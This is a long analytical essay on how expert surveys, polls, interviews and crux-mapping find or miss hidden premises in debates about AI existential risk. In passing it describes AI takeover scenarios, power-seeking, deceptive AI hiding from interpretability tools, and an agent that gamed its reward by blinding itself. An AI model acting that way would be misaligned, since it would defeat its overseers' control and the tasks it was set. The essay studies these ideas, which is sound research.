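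Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three estimates, then averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap appears in the raw 2023 answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. Adamczewski found that the median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, but only a 2% chance that they could do every occupation.

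These answers are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered each question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and many respondents would presumably have given inconsistent dates if they had answered both without noticing the connection.

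Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. The questions differed in other ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before answering the occupation question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that would be hard to automate may have led them to choose a later date.

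Respondents may also think that a job is more than its tasks. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, the safety researcher Daniel Filan imagined Google with unlimited human-level language models, which would be like hiring an infinite number of graduates. He doubted that this would automate the company, because it would soon run out of people to supervise the graduates. Supervising is itself a task, so a machine that could do every task could do that too. But someone who hears "every task" may picture a list of separate assignments and forget the work of coordinating them.

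If this is right, the hidden premise was in the analysis as well as the answers. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising because they see the two questions as nearly the same, but their respondents evidently did not. They found the gap only because they had asked both questions. With the task question alone, they would have reported 2047, and the large sample would have made that estimate look precise. Comparing wordings can therefore reveal that a questionnaire's authors share an assumption, but only if they happen to vary the wording at the right point. Even then, the comparison doesn't show what the assumption is.

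Few readers see the discrepancy. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Six gave only the task date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. To fix this, Adamczewski pools the answers, which yields a 50% chance by 2073. A single date is harder to cherry-pick, but pooling also removes the evidence that respondents were thinking about two different things. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable".

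The 2023 edition is the latest with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but its blog archive showed nothing further by May 2026. The 2023 survey's forecast dates are now outdated. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for human-level AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The puzzle about tasks and occupations does not depend on the dates being right.

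### When the answer has to be a percentage

Some changes of wording matter less. AI Impacts worded its question about human extinction or similar disempowerment in three ways, and the median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third. A separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes also had a median of 5%. But all four questions required a percentage, so comparing them could not show whether asking for a percentage was itself a problem.

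There is some evidence that a question's format can affect estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than other respondents' estimates. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. It adds that if the effect were general, people who had thought hard about AI risk should have cut their estimates drastically, but their estimates are similar to or slightly higher than other people's.

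A single percentage may also be the wrong kind of answer. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, compares AI risk to rolling a die when you have seen only three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the chance of rolling one is at least 17%. Up to four sides could have stars, so the chance could be as high as 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 33%. Someone who asks only for a probability gets the 33% figure and cannot tell how much of it rests on ignorance.

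Lohn proposes recording three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert with certainties of 0.25 and 0.75 and no ignorance therefore gives a probability of 25%, but so does one with certainties of 0.001 and 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. The two would appear to agree in an ordinary survey. To tell them apart, Lohn would add two questions, asking how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

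Lohn's extra questions would help by showing whether respondents who give the same percentage have the same reasons for it, which the percentage alone hides. But Lohn's formula assumes that ignorance can be left out when converting the certainties into a probability. Lohn also concedes that the methods for combining several experts' answers can give strange and conflicting results.

### What an "other" option can show

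Questionnaire authors who worry about having missed something often add an "other" option. Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did this in a survey they ran in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was to have happened in each of five ways:

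- A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, turn on humans once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, or causes one that would not otherwise have happened.
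- People deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war.

Clarke and colleagues chose these five scenarios because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. The median probability for each was between 10% and 12.5%, but for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the listed scenarios and 25% for "other". Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up, and the rest had been explored in less detail than the five.

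This is good evidence that the list left out something respondents took seriously, but the 20% is a total for everything unlisted. It would be the same whether most respondents were thinking of one neglected scenario or each had a different one. It also doesn't show what premise the list left out. Perhaps the five scenarios all assume that a catastrophe has one main cause, and respondents expected several causes to combine, but the percentage cannot confirm this. Only the written comments could, and Clarke and colleagues left them out of the abbreviated results they published.

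An "other" option also works only if respondents have noticed what is missing. If all 75 had shared the authors' view of how AI could go wrong, they would have given "other" almost no probability, whether or not that view was correct. Clarke explains in a comment that respondents were told not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That probably made the estimates more careful, but it also excluded possibilities they had barely considered.

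Respondents use an "other" option less when they can easily ignore it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and only 115 added one of their own. Three quarters of them thought their addition deserved substantial or extreme concern. Clarke and colleagues had asked people to spread probability across all the options, including "other", so respondents had to consider how much the list had missed.

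The question also defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, a premise many respondents may have overlooked. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented if it had been built in time. One author replied that they had intended to include such cases but should have said so. Another reader objected that the question combined the dangers of too much AI and too little. Some of the 20% may therefore reflect different readings of "due to AI".

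### Inviting respondents to object

CaML's polls tested a more direct approach, described in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026). In June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward put seven statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and invited them to say if the questions were ambiguous or "embed false assumptions".

Some respondents objected to the premises of the statements. One statement was that "partially aligned" AI systems are likely to keep their values when they reflect on them. A respondent answered that "partially aligned" has no meaning here, because a system either settles into good values or does not. Another statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A respondent called this the wrong question, because whatever eventually works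 will look nothing like current training.

The organisers replied that both objectors should vote "disagree". This kept the polls simple but grouped people who rejected a question with people who accepted it and answered no. On pretraining, "disagree" covered both people who think later training is enough and people who think no current method will work. The votes do not distinguish these two groups, although the groups differ more from each other than either does from many people who agreed.

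Voters also meant different things by "alignment". One statement was that aligning AI to humans would in practice avoid moral catastrophes for animals. One voter took alignment to mean serving the goals of users and creators, which has nothing to do with banning factory farms. Another thought it required an understanding of good and bad, so an aligned system would try to reduce the suffering of wild animals. They disagreed mostly about the meaning of the word, which the statement didn't define.

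In July the organisers first had a panel of 14 researchers privately rate 14 statements from -5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). They added clarifications after the panel's feedback, then opened 15 polls to the forum and received 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. Voters still objected to some of the questions. Asked whether most evidence of misalignment is really models role-playing a misaligned AI, one voter called the question meaningless because language models have no separate mode for being serious. Another said that a "post-AGI" world might already exist or might never exist, depending on the definition. A third responded to a question about whether model wellbeing conflicts with alignment by asking whether model wellbeing exists.

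The largest contrast on a technical question concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4. One panellist agreed only if developers apply strong training pressure or give the AI a lot of influence over training, and another said it depends on specifics. The statement includes no such conditions, so forum voters may have pictured an AI with more freedom to hide than some panellists did, but CaML did not ask the voters what they pictured. The panel's average could also easily be off by a point, because there were only 14 panellists and their answers were widely spread.

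Howie Lempel, a forum commenter, raised a more basic problem with the panel's makeup. By Lempel's count, about five of the 14 panellists mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. Lempel argued that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on these subjects. CaML had mentioned the slant only in its caveats at the end. The organisers accepted the criticism and offered to state the slant at the top, but defended the value of people who had thought deeply about the subject. The slant probably helps explain the panel's answers on suffering. The panel leaned towards putting extra effort into preventing astronomical suffering over preventing existential catastrophe (+1.2), while the forum leaned the other way (-1.2). It is less obvious how the slant would affect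 views on interpretability.

The selection also matters for finding assumptions, because people object only to those they notice and reject. The panel and the forum readers both came from circles where many people take for granted that AI and animals raise serious moral questions. They were well placed to spot an unclear definition of suffering, but less likely to question whether suffering matters.

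### Asking without a list

In an open interview, respondents choose which subjects to raise. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts five broad questions between March 2023 and February 2024: what the first human-level AI will look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the safety community might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the community has made. The questions changed gradually in response to feedback, which can't happen in a survey that needs identical wording.

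The interviewer also recorded objections that a rating scale would have missed. Participants often said the definition of human-level AI was bad and answered using their own. Several pointed out that AI improves at different rates on different tasks, so a system may be superhuman at some while still failing at others. Many were reluctant to name the most likely route to catastrophe, and four leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story. Clarke and colleagues had asked their respondents to divide probability among short stories, and people with this doubt would have had little choice but to put their probability under "other".

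In the interviewer's counts, "Seven respondents held this view" means that at least seven held it and thought it important enough to bring up, not that the other ten disagreed. For instance, seven accepted some version of the story in which misaligned AI takes over and two explicitly rejected it, so the views of the remaining eight are unknown. A poll would have collected a rating from everyone. The counts also can't reveal an assumption that all 17 took for granted, because none of them would mention it and it would get the same count as a view that nobody holds.

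The question about mistakes partly avoided this problem by asking people to criticise their own field. Nine respondents thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments. Jamie Bernardi said the older picture of AGI, as an agent reasoning its way to intelligence from first principles, no longer fits systems that get their abilities from huge amounts of data. On this view, an AI that sought power might do so because it had learned to from people, not because of instrumental convergence. Four respondents thought people in the field defer too much to a few leading thinkers, and one suspected that many do so without realising it.

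The criticism that came closest to identifying an unstated premise was from Gillian Hadfield, who studies how societies make and follow rules, in answer to a question that did not mention values. Hadfield argued that researchers trained in science and engineering often assume that there is a set of norms everyone can agree on, which they call "human values". According to Hadfield, social scientists see norms as patterns that emerge from people's behaviour towards one another and change with it. If so, a researcher who tries to build a fixed list of values into an AI may have misunderstood what values are. Others in the field had already questioned whether human preferences are coherent, but Hadfield's objection is different, because norms could be coherent and still keep changing.

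## Do AI safety researchers know what their colleagues believe?

Hadfield's criticism includes a claim about what researchers trained in engineering tend to assume. Such claims are common in debates about AI safety, and people usually base them on the colleagues they know and the posts they read. A survey can check them by asking each person whether they agree with a statement, and then what share of the group they think agrees with it.

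The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their own profession this way in 2009. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues later copied the design in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), where they quote the philosophers' suspicion that a field's received wisdom may reflect only "what most people think most people think". This matters in a search for unexamined premises because authors seldom defend a premise they believe their readers already accept.

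### Two ways to misjudge a group

In pluralistic ignorance, most people in a group privately doubt something they think the others accept. A group can also show false consensus, where people overestimate how many others share their view. The table shows how to tell the two apart from the paired answers, using an invented group of 100 researchers and a single premise.

| Situation | Share who accept the premise | Prediction by those who accept it | Prediction by those who reject it | Average prediction |
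|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate picture | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False consensus | 30% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Known agreement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If 70 of 100 researchers reject the premise, pluralistic ignorance would mean that each of them believes only 30 do. Under false consensus, the 30 who accept it would think 60 people do, and the 70 who reject it would think 80 people do. The false-consensus errors nearly cancel, so the average prediction is that 32% accept the premise, close to the actual 30%. An analyst would have to split the predictions by the predictor's own view to notice the errors.

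If nearly all researchers accept a premise and know that their colleagues do too, a survey will find no gap between what researchers believe and what their colleagues think they believe, whether or not anyone has tested the premise.

The classic study of pluralistic ignorance is Prentice and Miller's 1993 report on attitudes to drinking at Princeton. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that simulate participants in psychology experiments, reconstructs three of their studies, with 468 students in total. On an 11-point scale, students typically rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student. In a study about a ban on beer kegs, this misperception was associated with less willingness to act and greater alienation. Something similar could happen in a research field if people who doubt a premise think they are alone and so don't write down their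 objections.

### AE Studio's 2024 survey

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through a post on LessWrong. It ran a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Respondents rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale, and later rated "I think the community believes X" for the same statements, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

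The alignment researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues preferred. They were most excited about testing models and studying their internal workings, less excited about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least excited about theory.

Respondents predicted their colleagues' views less accurately on other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the community did. They also expected colleagues to see alignment research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, but the answers leaned fairly strongly the other way. AE Studio suggests that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work adds little to the pace, although two respondents complained that the questions on this topic were unclear. A plausible reason for the difference in accuracy is that papers and job titles show what colleagues work on,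 while researchers share their expectations about AGI mainly in conversation, and only a few write posts about them.

AE Studio looked for false consensus and describes its results that way, but errors like these are closer to pluralistic ignorance. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive within five years, but believes most colleagues expect it, underestimates support for their own view. The data may also contain false consensus. AE Studio has published the anonymised answers and its analysis code as *Alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can check by splitting the predictions according to respondents' own views.

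Respondents also overestimated how highly their colleagues value intelligence, and underestimated how much they value a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. AE Studio's fuller account reports that the effective altruists overestimated the value placed on intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and that the error was smaller among the alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), a version that leaves out the effective altruists, gives the same 2.5 for the alignment researchers, probably by mistake.

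The wording of the prediction questions may have exaggerated some of the gaps. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers agree with a statement and everyone knows it. If a survey then asks whether the community as a whole believes the statement, all 100 can reasonably say yes. A chart would show 60% agreement against 100% predicted agreement, though nobody was mistaken. This may explain some of the smaller errors, but not those about AGI and capabilities, where respondents placed the community on the wrong side of the question. For example, more than 55% of the alignment researchers agreed that their field should be more multidisciplinary. They had expected a lukewarm response, which AE Studio counts as a misprediction, but "lukewarm" fairly describes a majority that size. AE Studio suggests that a future survey could ask people to predict the whole distribution of answers.

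### Who counts as the community

One commenter quit AE Studio's questionnaire partway through because it was long, and guessed that those who finished it were mostly junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Still, most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. When predicting what "the community" believed, many respondents may have been thinking of well-known researchers who did not take the survey. If those researchers did expect AGI by 2029, the predictions were wrong only about the people who replied.

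The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed predicted that their community would rate the promise of work on AI risk and existential risk at 4.43 out of 5, but the respondents' own average was 3.84. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic brought up a 2020 survey with different results. AE Studio acknowledged that its respondents' predictions were closer to the 2020 results than to their own answers. So the respondents may have understood their movement well but been an unusual sample of it. Opinion could also have changed since 2020, and the earlier survey seems to have asked how much money each cause should get, not how promising it was. AE Studio's explanation for the gap is that people infer what the movement believes from what its biggest funders pay for.

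In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Bensinger invited readers to guess the results of the 2021 survey before he published them. One reader, who wrote out his reasoning, expected MIRI staff to make up a quarter of the respondents and to average 40% on the first question, with everyone else averaging 7%. He was nearly right about the share of MIRI staff, who were 19% of the respondents who named an employer. But MIRI staff averaged 70% and those with other employers about 19%, so he had underestimated how worried both groups were. Bensinger's own prediction in 2017 had erred in the opposite direction.

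### Language researchers on each other

Michael and colleagues ran a more precise version of the paired design in May and June 2022 with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which builds software to handle human language. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then estimated what share of the target group would agree, using 20-percentage-point bands. The analysis covers the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who met that condition.

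The table shows some of the largest gaps and one question where the predictions were almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues calculated the average prediction by treating each band as its midpoint.

| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
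| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 65% | 88% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Most recent work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

On the scaling question, a survey without predictions would have found only that 17% of researchers thought existing methods would be enough if they had more data and computing power. The predictions also showed that researchers thought their field was split almost evenly. The survey closed five months before the release of ChatGPT, so neither result is a guide to current opinion.

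Guesswork could also produce such a gap. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to choose the middle band, which pulls the average prediction towards 50% whatever the true figure. The gaps will then be largest where actual opinion is most lopsided. The two largest gaps in the table fit this pattern, with predictions of 47% and 53%, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge the possibility. The row on explainable models is better evidence of a shared misconception, because opinion was evenly divided and the average prediction was well below half. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues thought some language problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, by 12 to 19 points. Half thought so, including 65% of women and 42% of men, and the predictions were closer to the men's answers.

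Respondents' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who said they were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points, although the differences between most groups were not statistically significant.

The sample overrepresented Americans, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Academics made up 73% and were keener than industry respondents on learning from neighbouring sciences. But 68% of industry respondents also agreed with that statement, well above the predicted 53%, so the surplus of academics cannot explain the whole gap between predicted and actual agreement.

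### Later surveys

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* to estimate the chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. Participants then predicted the median answer of their own expert group, and part of their pay depended on how accurate these predictions were. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy predicted a median of 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Seven professional forecasters predicted 30%, and their actual median was 15%. Academics in philosophy, cognitive science and related fields predicted 33%, close to their actual median of 35%.

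All three groups predicted about a third, even though their actual views differed greatly. So the academics may have been accurate mainly because their real median happened to be near that number. Caviola and Saad mention social pressure against admitting to short timelines as one possible reason for the errors. Another is that the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, and participants didn't allow for this. One participant did, and so expected higher estimates from experts on digital minds.

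CaML's 2026 polls had a similar purpose, but they asked voters only for their own views and not for predictions of how others would vote. Brazilek and colleagues introduced the July round by saying that people they had talked to held "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* calls for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field and names Caviola's work on digital minds as a model. Adding a prediction to each poll would have been an easy first step, and would have shown how far those intuitions were from the votes.

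### The premises it can reach

The paired design can show that a supposedly shared premise is not shared. In 2024, for example, a new researcher might have chosen a quick project over a slow one because everyone in the field seemed to expect AGI by 2029, although most of AE Studio's respondents did not. Revealing this is a correction, in the terms used earlier. It can also be a step towards testing the premise, because doubters who learn that others doubt it too have less reason to keep quiet.

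None of the errors that AE Studio highlights concerns the six premises of Carlsmith's argument. The premise about power-seeking would be a good one to include in the next survey, since the few safety researchers in Field's sample were lukewarm about self-preservation drives. Safety researchers may overestimate their colleagues' confidence in this premise, but to find out, the survey would have to ask them to predict their colleagues' answers.

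A survey can only cover statements that someone has thought to write down. Michael and colleagues looked for issues that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about. They also wanted issues on which people assume that most of the field agrees with them, because these help reveal mistaken beliefs about the group. But they brainstormed the list among themselves, so it could not include a premise that none of them had noticed.

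The NLP Community Metasurvey gave respondents more room to object than CaML did, with an option to call a question ill-posed and a comment box after each section. It found that 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that AI systems should not be described as making decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and the uses. The argument from power-seeking also needs some form of the premise that AI systems make decisions. Safety researchers had not overlooked this premise, since Carlsmith states his version explicitly when he defines agentic systems.

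## What does mapping cruxes leave out?

Survey designers have to choose their statements before anyone answers. People who look for cruxes start from a disagreement and work back to the claims it depends on, so they might reach premises that no survey designer would have thought to include. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the best-known method, the double crux, for its own staff and classes.

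### The double crux

Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, explained the method to the public. Two people disagree about a claim, A. They look for a second claim, B, that meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who accepts A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

CFAR illustrates a double crux with a dispute over whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One person thinks they should, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The other thinks this is wishful thinking. The claim that uniforms have this effect is a double crux if each person would switch sides on learning they were wrong about it. Ideally, the claim is also easier to check than the original question.

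The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be one of confidence, where one person thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing specific test cases.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes separately and they compare lists, or they search together by saying what would change their minds.
4. Imagine B settled each way, and check for unspoken doubts about whether that would really settle A.
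5. Repeat, going from B to a further claim C and so on, until they reach something they can research or test.

CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone settles it, because the two people now agree on what their dispute depends on.

### Why agreed premises drop out

A double crux must be a claim that both people disagree about, so a pair looking for one will pass over any premise they both accept, even if a conclusion depends on it. Most pairs will therefore miss a premise that nearly everyone in the group shares. If 95% of a group accept a premise, two members picked at random will disagree about it 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If 99% accept it, the figure is about 2%.

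By definition, a search for cruxes misses premises that both people accept, but in practice it can find some of them. CFAR allows for differences in confidence, so a premise could come up if one person is 99% sure of it and the other 70%. The search reliably misses only premises that people accept with similar confidence.

The results also depend on who takes part. A safety researcher paired with a sceptical academic could easily find the claim about off switches that separated the two groups in Field's survey. But, like the survey, the pair would miss anything that both groups take for granted.

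In step 3, CFAR tells people to look for cruxes that their partner is likely to reject, so they discard the agreed ones when they compare lists. They could also list cruxes that their partner would accept, and keep the agreed ones. Any claim that both people list and both accept is a shared premise on which at least one conclusion depends. But people can only list premises they have noticed.

Crux mapping works better on unstated premises that two people disagree about than on ones they share. A CFAR instructor gave the example of someone who is sure that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, because of textbooks, school experiments and trust in science. That evidence is irrelevant if the person is on the moon. If one person assumes they are on Earth and the other assumes they are on the moon, they can argue about gravity for a long time before either mentions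 where they are, though a search for cruxes might bring this out. But if they are on the moon and both assume they are on Earth, they will agree about gravity and have no disagreement to examine.

A successful double crux can even add a shared premise. Once the two people in the dispute over uniforms agree that the answer depends on class distinctions, both have accepted that reducing those distinctions would be enough to justify uniforms. They test this only through the imaginative exercise in step 4.

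### When there is no crux to find

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that beliefs about difficult questions usually rest on many fairly weak considerations rather than a single claim. An atheist might think that suffering is the best argument against God, and still be an atheist after deciding that the argument fails. A double crux is rarer still, because the same claim has to be decisive for both people. Lewis and a colleague had a bet on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind if he lost, but saw no reason why the colleague should do the same.

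Lewis also proposes a way to test whether a claimed crux is real. If a person would abandon a belief on learning that its crux was false, then the belief can be true only if the crux is true, so they should never be more confident in the belief than in the crux. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, cannot be treating the recession as a crux. Lewis offered odds of five to one that people trained in the method would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases.

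The CFAR instructor agreed that double cruxes are hard to find, and that most of the complete successes they could recall were between CFAR staff. But they thought single decisive considerations were more common than Lewis supposed, particularly when people with similar goals are deciding what to do. Most disputes about existential risk from AI are not like that. CFAR's original account also allowed for Lewis's problem. It mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" and advises them to say so and carry on.

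Even a careful search for cruxes can miss a shared premise. Suppose a researcher has eight reasons for a belief and would keep it as long as five of them held. None of the eight is a crux, because the researcher could lose any three and keep the belief. But suppose four of the reasons depend on the same unnoticed assumption. That assumption is a crux, because if it is false, only four reasons are left and the researcher would give up the belief.

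Lewis proposes an alternative based on watching good philosophers argue. Each side offers its strongest considerations, and the two sides discuss them in order of how much they might change someone's mind. This doesn't require a single decisive claim, and later exercises went further by measuring numerically how much a claim matters. But Lewis's ranking still depends partly on how much the two sides disagree about each consideration, so a premise both sides accept would come last.

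### A diagram of disputed claims

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah looked for cruxes across a whole field. They drew a diagram linking "important and controversial hypotheses" to the arguments, scenarios and research approaches each one favours. One question in the diagram is whether the first AGI will be best understood as a single agent pursuing goals without limit. They think this is a strong crux for the worry about a superintelligence that resists correction, and for the view that developers need something close to a proof of safety. People who answer no may expect something more like a large collection of specialised AI services.

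The arrows stand for evidence or loose connections, not logical implication. Some are labelled yes, no or defer, with a reason beside the label, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow if they disagree with the reason. Such loose links suit the kind of belief Lewis describes, because several arrows can lead into a box without any of them being decisive.

Cottier and Shah later thought they had chosen ideas for their diagram by two tests. An idea had to be closely connected to the problem of AI systems working against humans, and somebody had to have explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. The second test rules out any premise that nobody has explained, although at least one box, on whether capable systems tend to become rational agents, was a common assumption that a researcher had only recently named. When a reader asked about a missing arrow, one of the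 pair replied that the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Another reader noticed that almost every box was technical and that the diagram left out whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

Cottier and Shah also said that they had left out some premises that were important but apparently uncontroversial among safety researchers. They gave four examples:

- **Orthogonality**, Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently.
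- **Complexity of value**, the claim that what people care about is too varied to capture in a simple rule, so an AI that followed such a rule would sacrifice things that matter.
- **Goodhart's Curse**, the claim that someone who pushes hard on an imperfect measure of what they want will tend to end up with cases where the measure is badly wrong. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that researchers rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.
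- **Deployment in a catastrophe-sensitive context**, meaning that people will use AI where its failures could lead to catastrophe.

This is the exclusion argument applied to a map of the whole field, and the mappers acknowledged it. Their caveat is useful because it names premises that a reader might otherwise not think about. But the map has no boxes or arrows for these four, so a reader who doubts orthogonality cannot see which other claims they should doubt. Cottier and Shah called the four "some examples", so there were presumably others. "Apparently uncontroversial" was also their own impression, and they did not report a survey to support it.

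Agreement can also break down later in the argument. Thorstad accepts that a system could go badly wrong if its goals had to be written out as simple instructions, but sees no reason to assume that superintelligent systems will need this, given how well language models already understand moral considerations. This challenges how people use complexity of value and Goodhart's Curse in arguments about catastrophe. The 2019 diagram has no boxes for this disagreement.

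### Adding probabilities

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project set out to turn the diagram into a working model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers a wider range of questions than Cottier and Shah did, including how AI capabilities might advance, whether safety research will help, and how people might lose control of AI. One part of the model deals with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what we can infer about AI from human evolution. People often bring these background ideas to the debate without arguing for them.

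The team built the model in software that can store probabilities. An arrow from one claim to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. The team planned for experts to supply estimates, which users could replace with their own to see how the chance of a catastrophe changed. In 2021 the team said this work was still largely at the planning stage, and the 2022 report describes only an initial implementation.

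The project still mainly mapped "key hypotheses, uncertainties, and disagreements". But the team also asked readers to point out anything in the model that seemed obvious, because others might disagree with it. This was a direct attempt to find agreed premises, although it can only find those already in the model.

### Writing out the whole argument

A mapper can go beyond disputed claims by writing out a complete argument, which has to include the steps everyone accepts because the conclusion does not follow without them. This is the best reply to the exclusion argument, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a good test of it. He gave each of his six premises a probability, and Open Philanthropy then published reviews by twelve people, most of whom did the same. Twenty-one superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) also rated the premises in 2023.

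The table gives the probability that each premise is true, assuming the earlier ones are. Ten to twelve reviewers rated each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | 70% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
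| 4. Power-seeking | 65% | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |

The reviewers came closest to agreeing on the last premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Eight of the ten who rated it gave it at least 70%. One gave it 50%, and the other, who gave it almost no chance, may have misread the question. The premise about incentives came next, with ten of eleven reviewers giving it 50% or more.

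Two of the reviewers would probably have missed the step they agreed on if they had looked for a double crux. Daniel Kokotajlo put the overall risk by 2070 at 65%, and Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, more than three million times lower. Yet both gave premise 6 a probability of 98%, and they nearly agreed on premise 1. The search would have taken them straight to alignment difficulty (75% against 0.1%) or disempowerment (95% against 0.5%).

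Premise 6 had received little scrutiny. Carlsmith gave it 95% while admitting that he hadn't "thought about this one very much". He said it could be false if intelligent systems tend to converge on similar goals, which would make a future under their control less bad, or if the AI systems that took over were conscious and happy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the reviewer who gave it 50%, suspected that the values of such systems would be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours.

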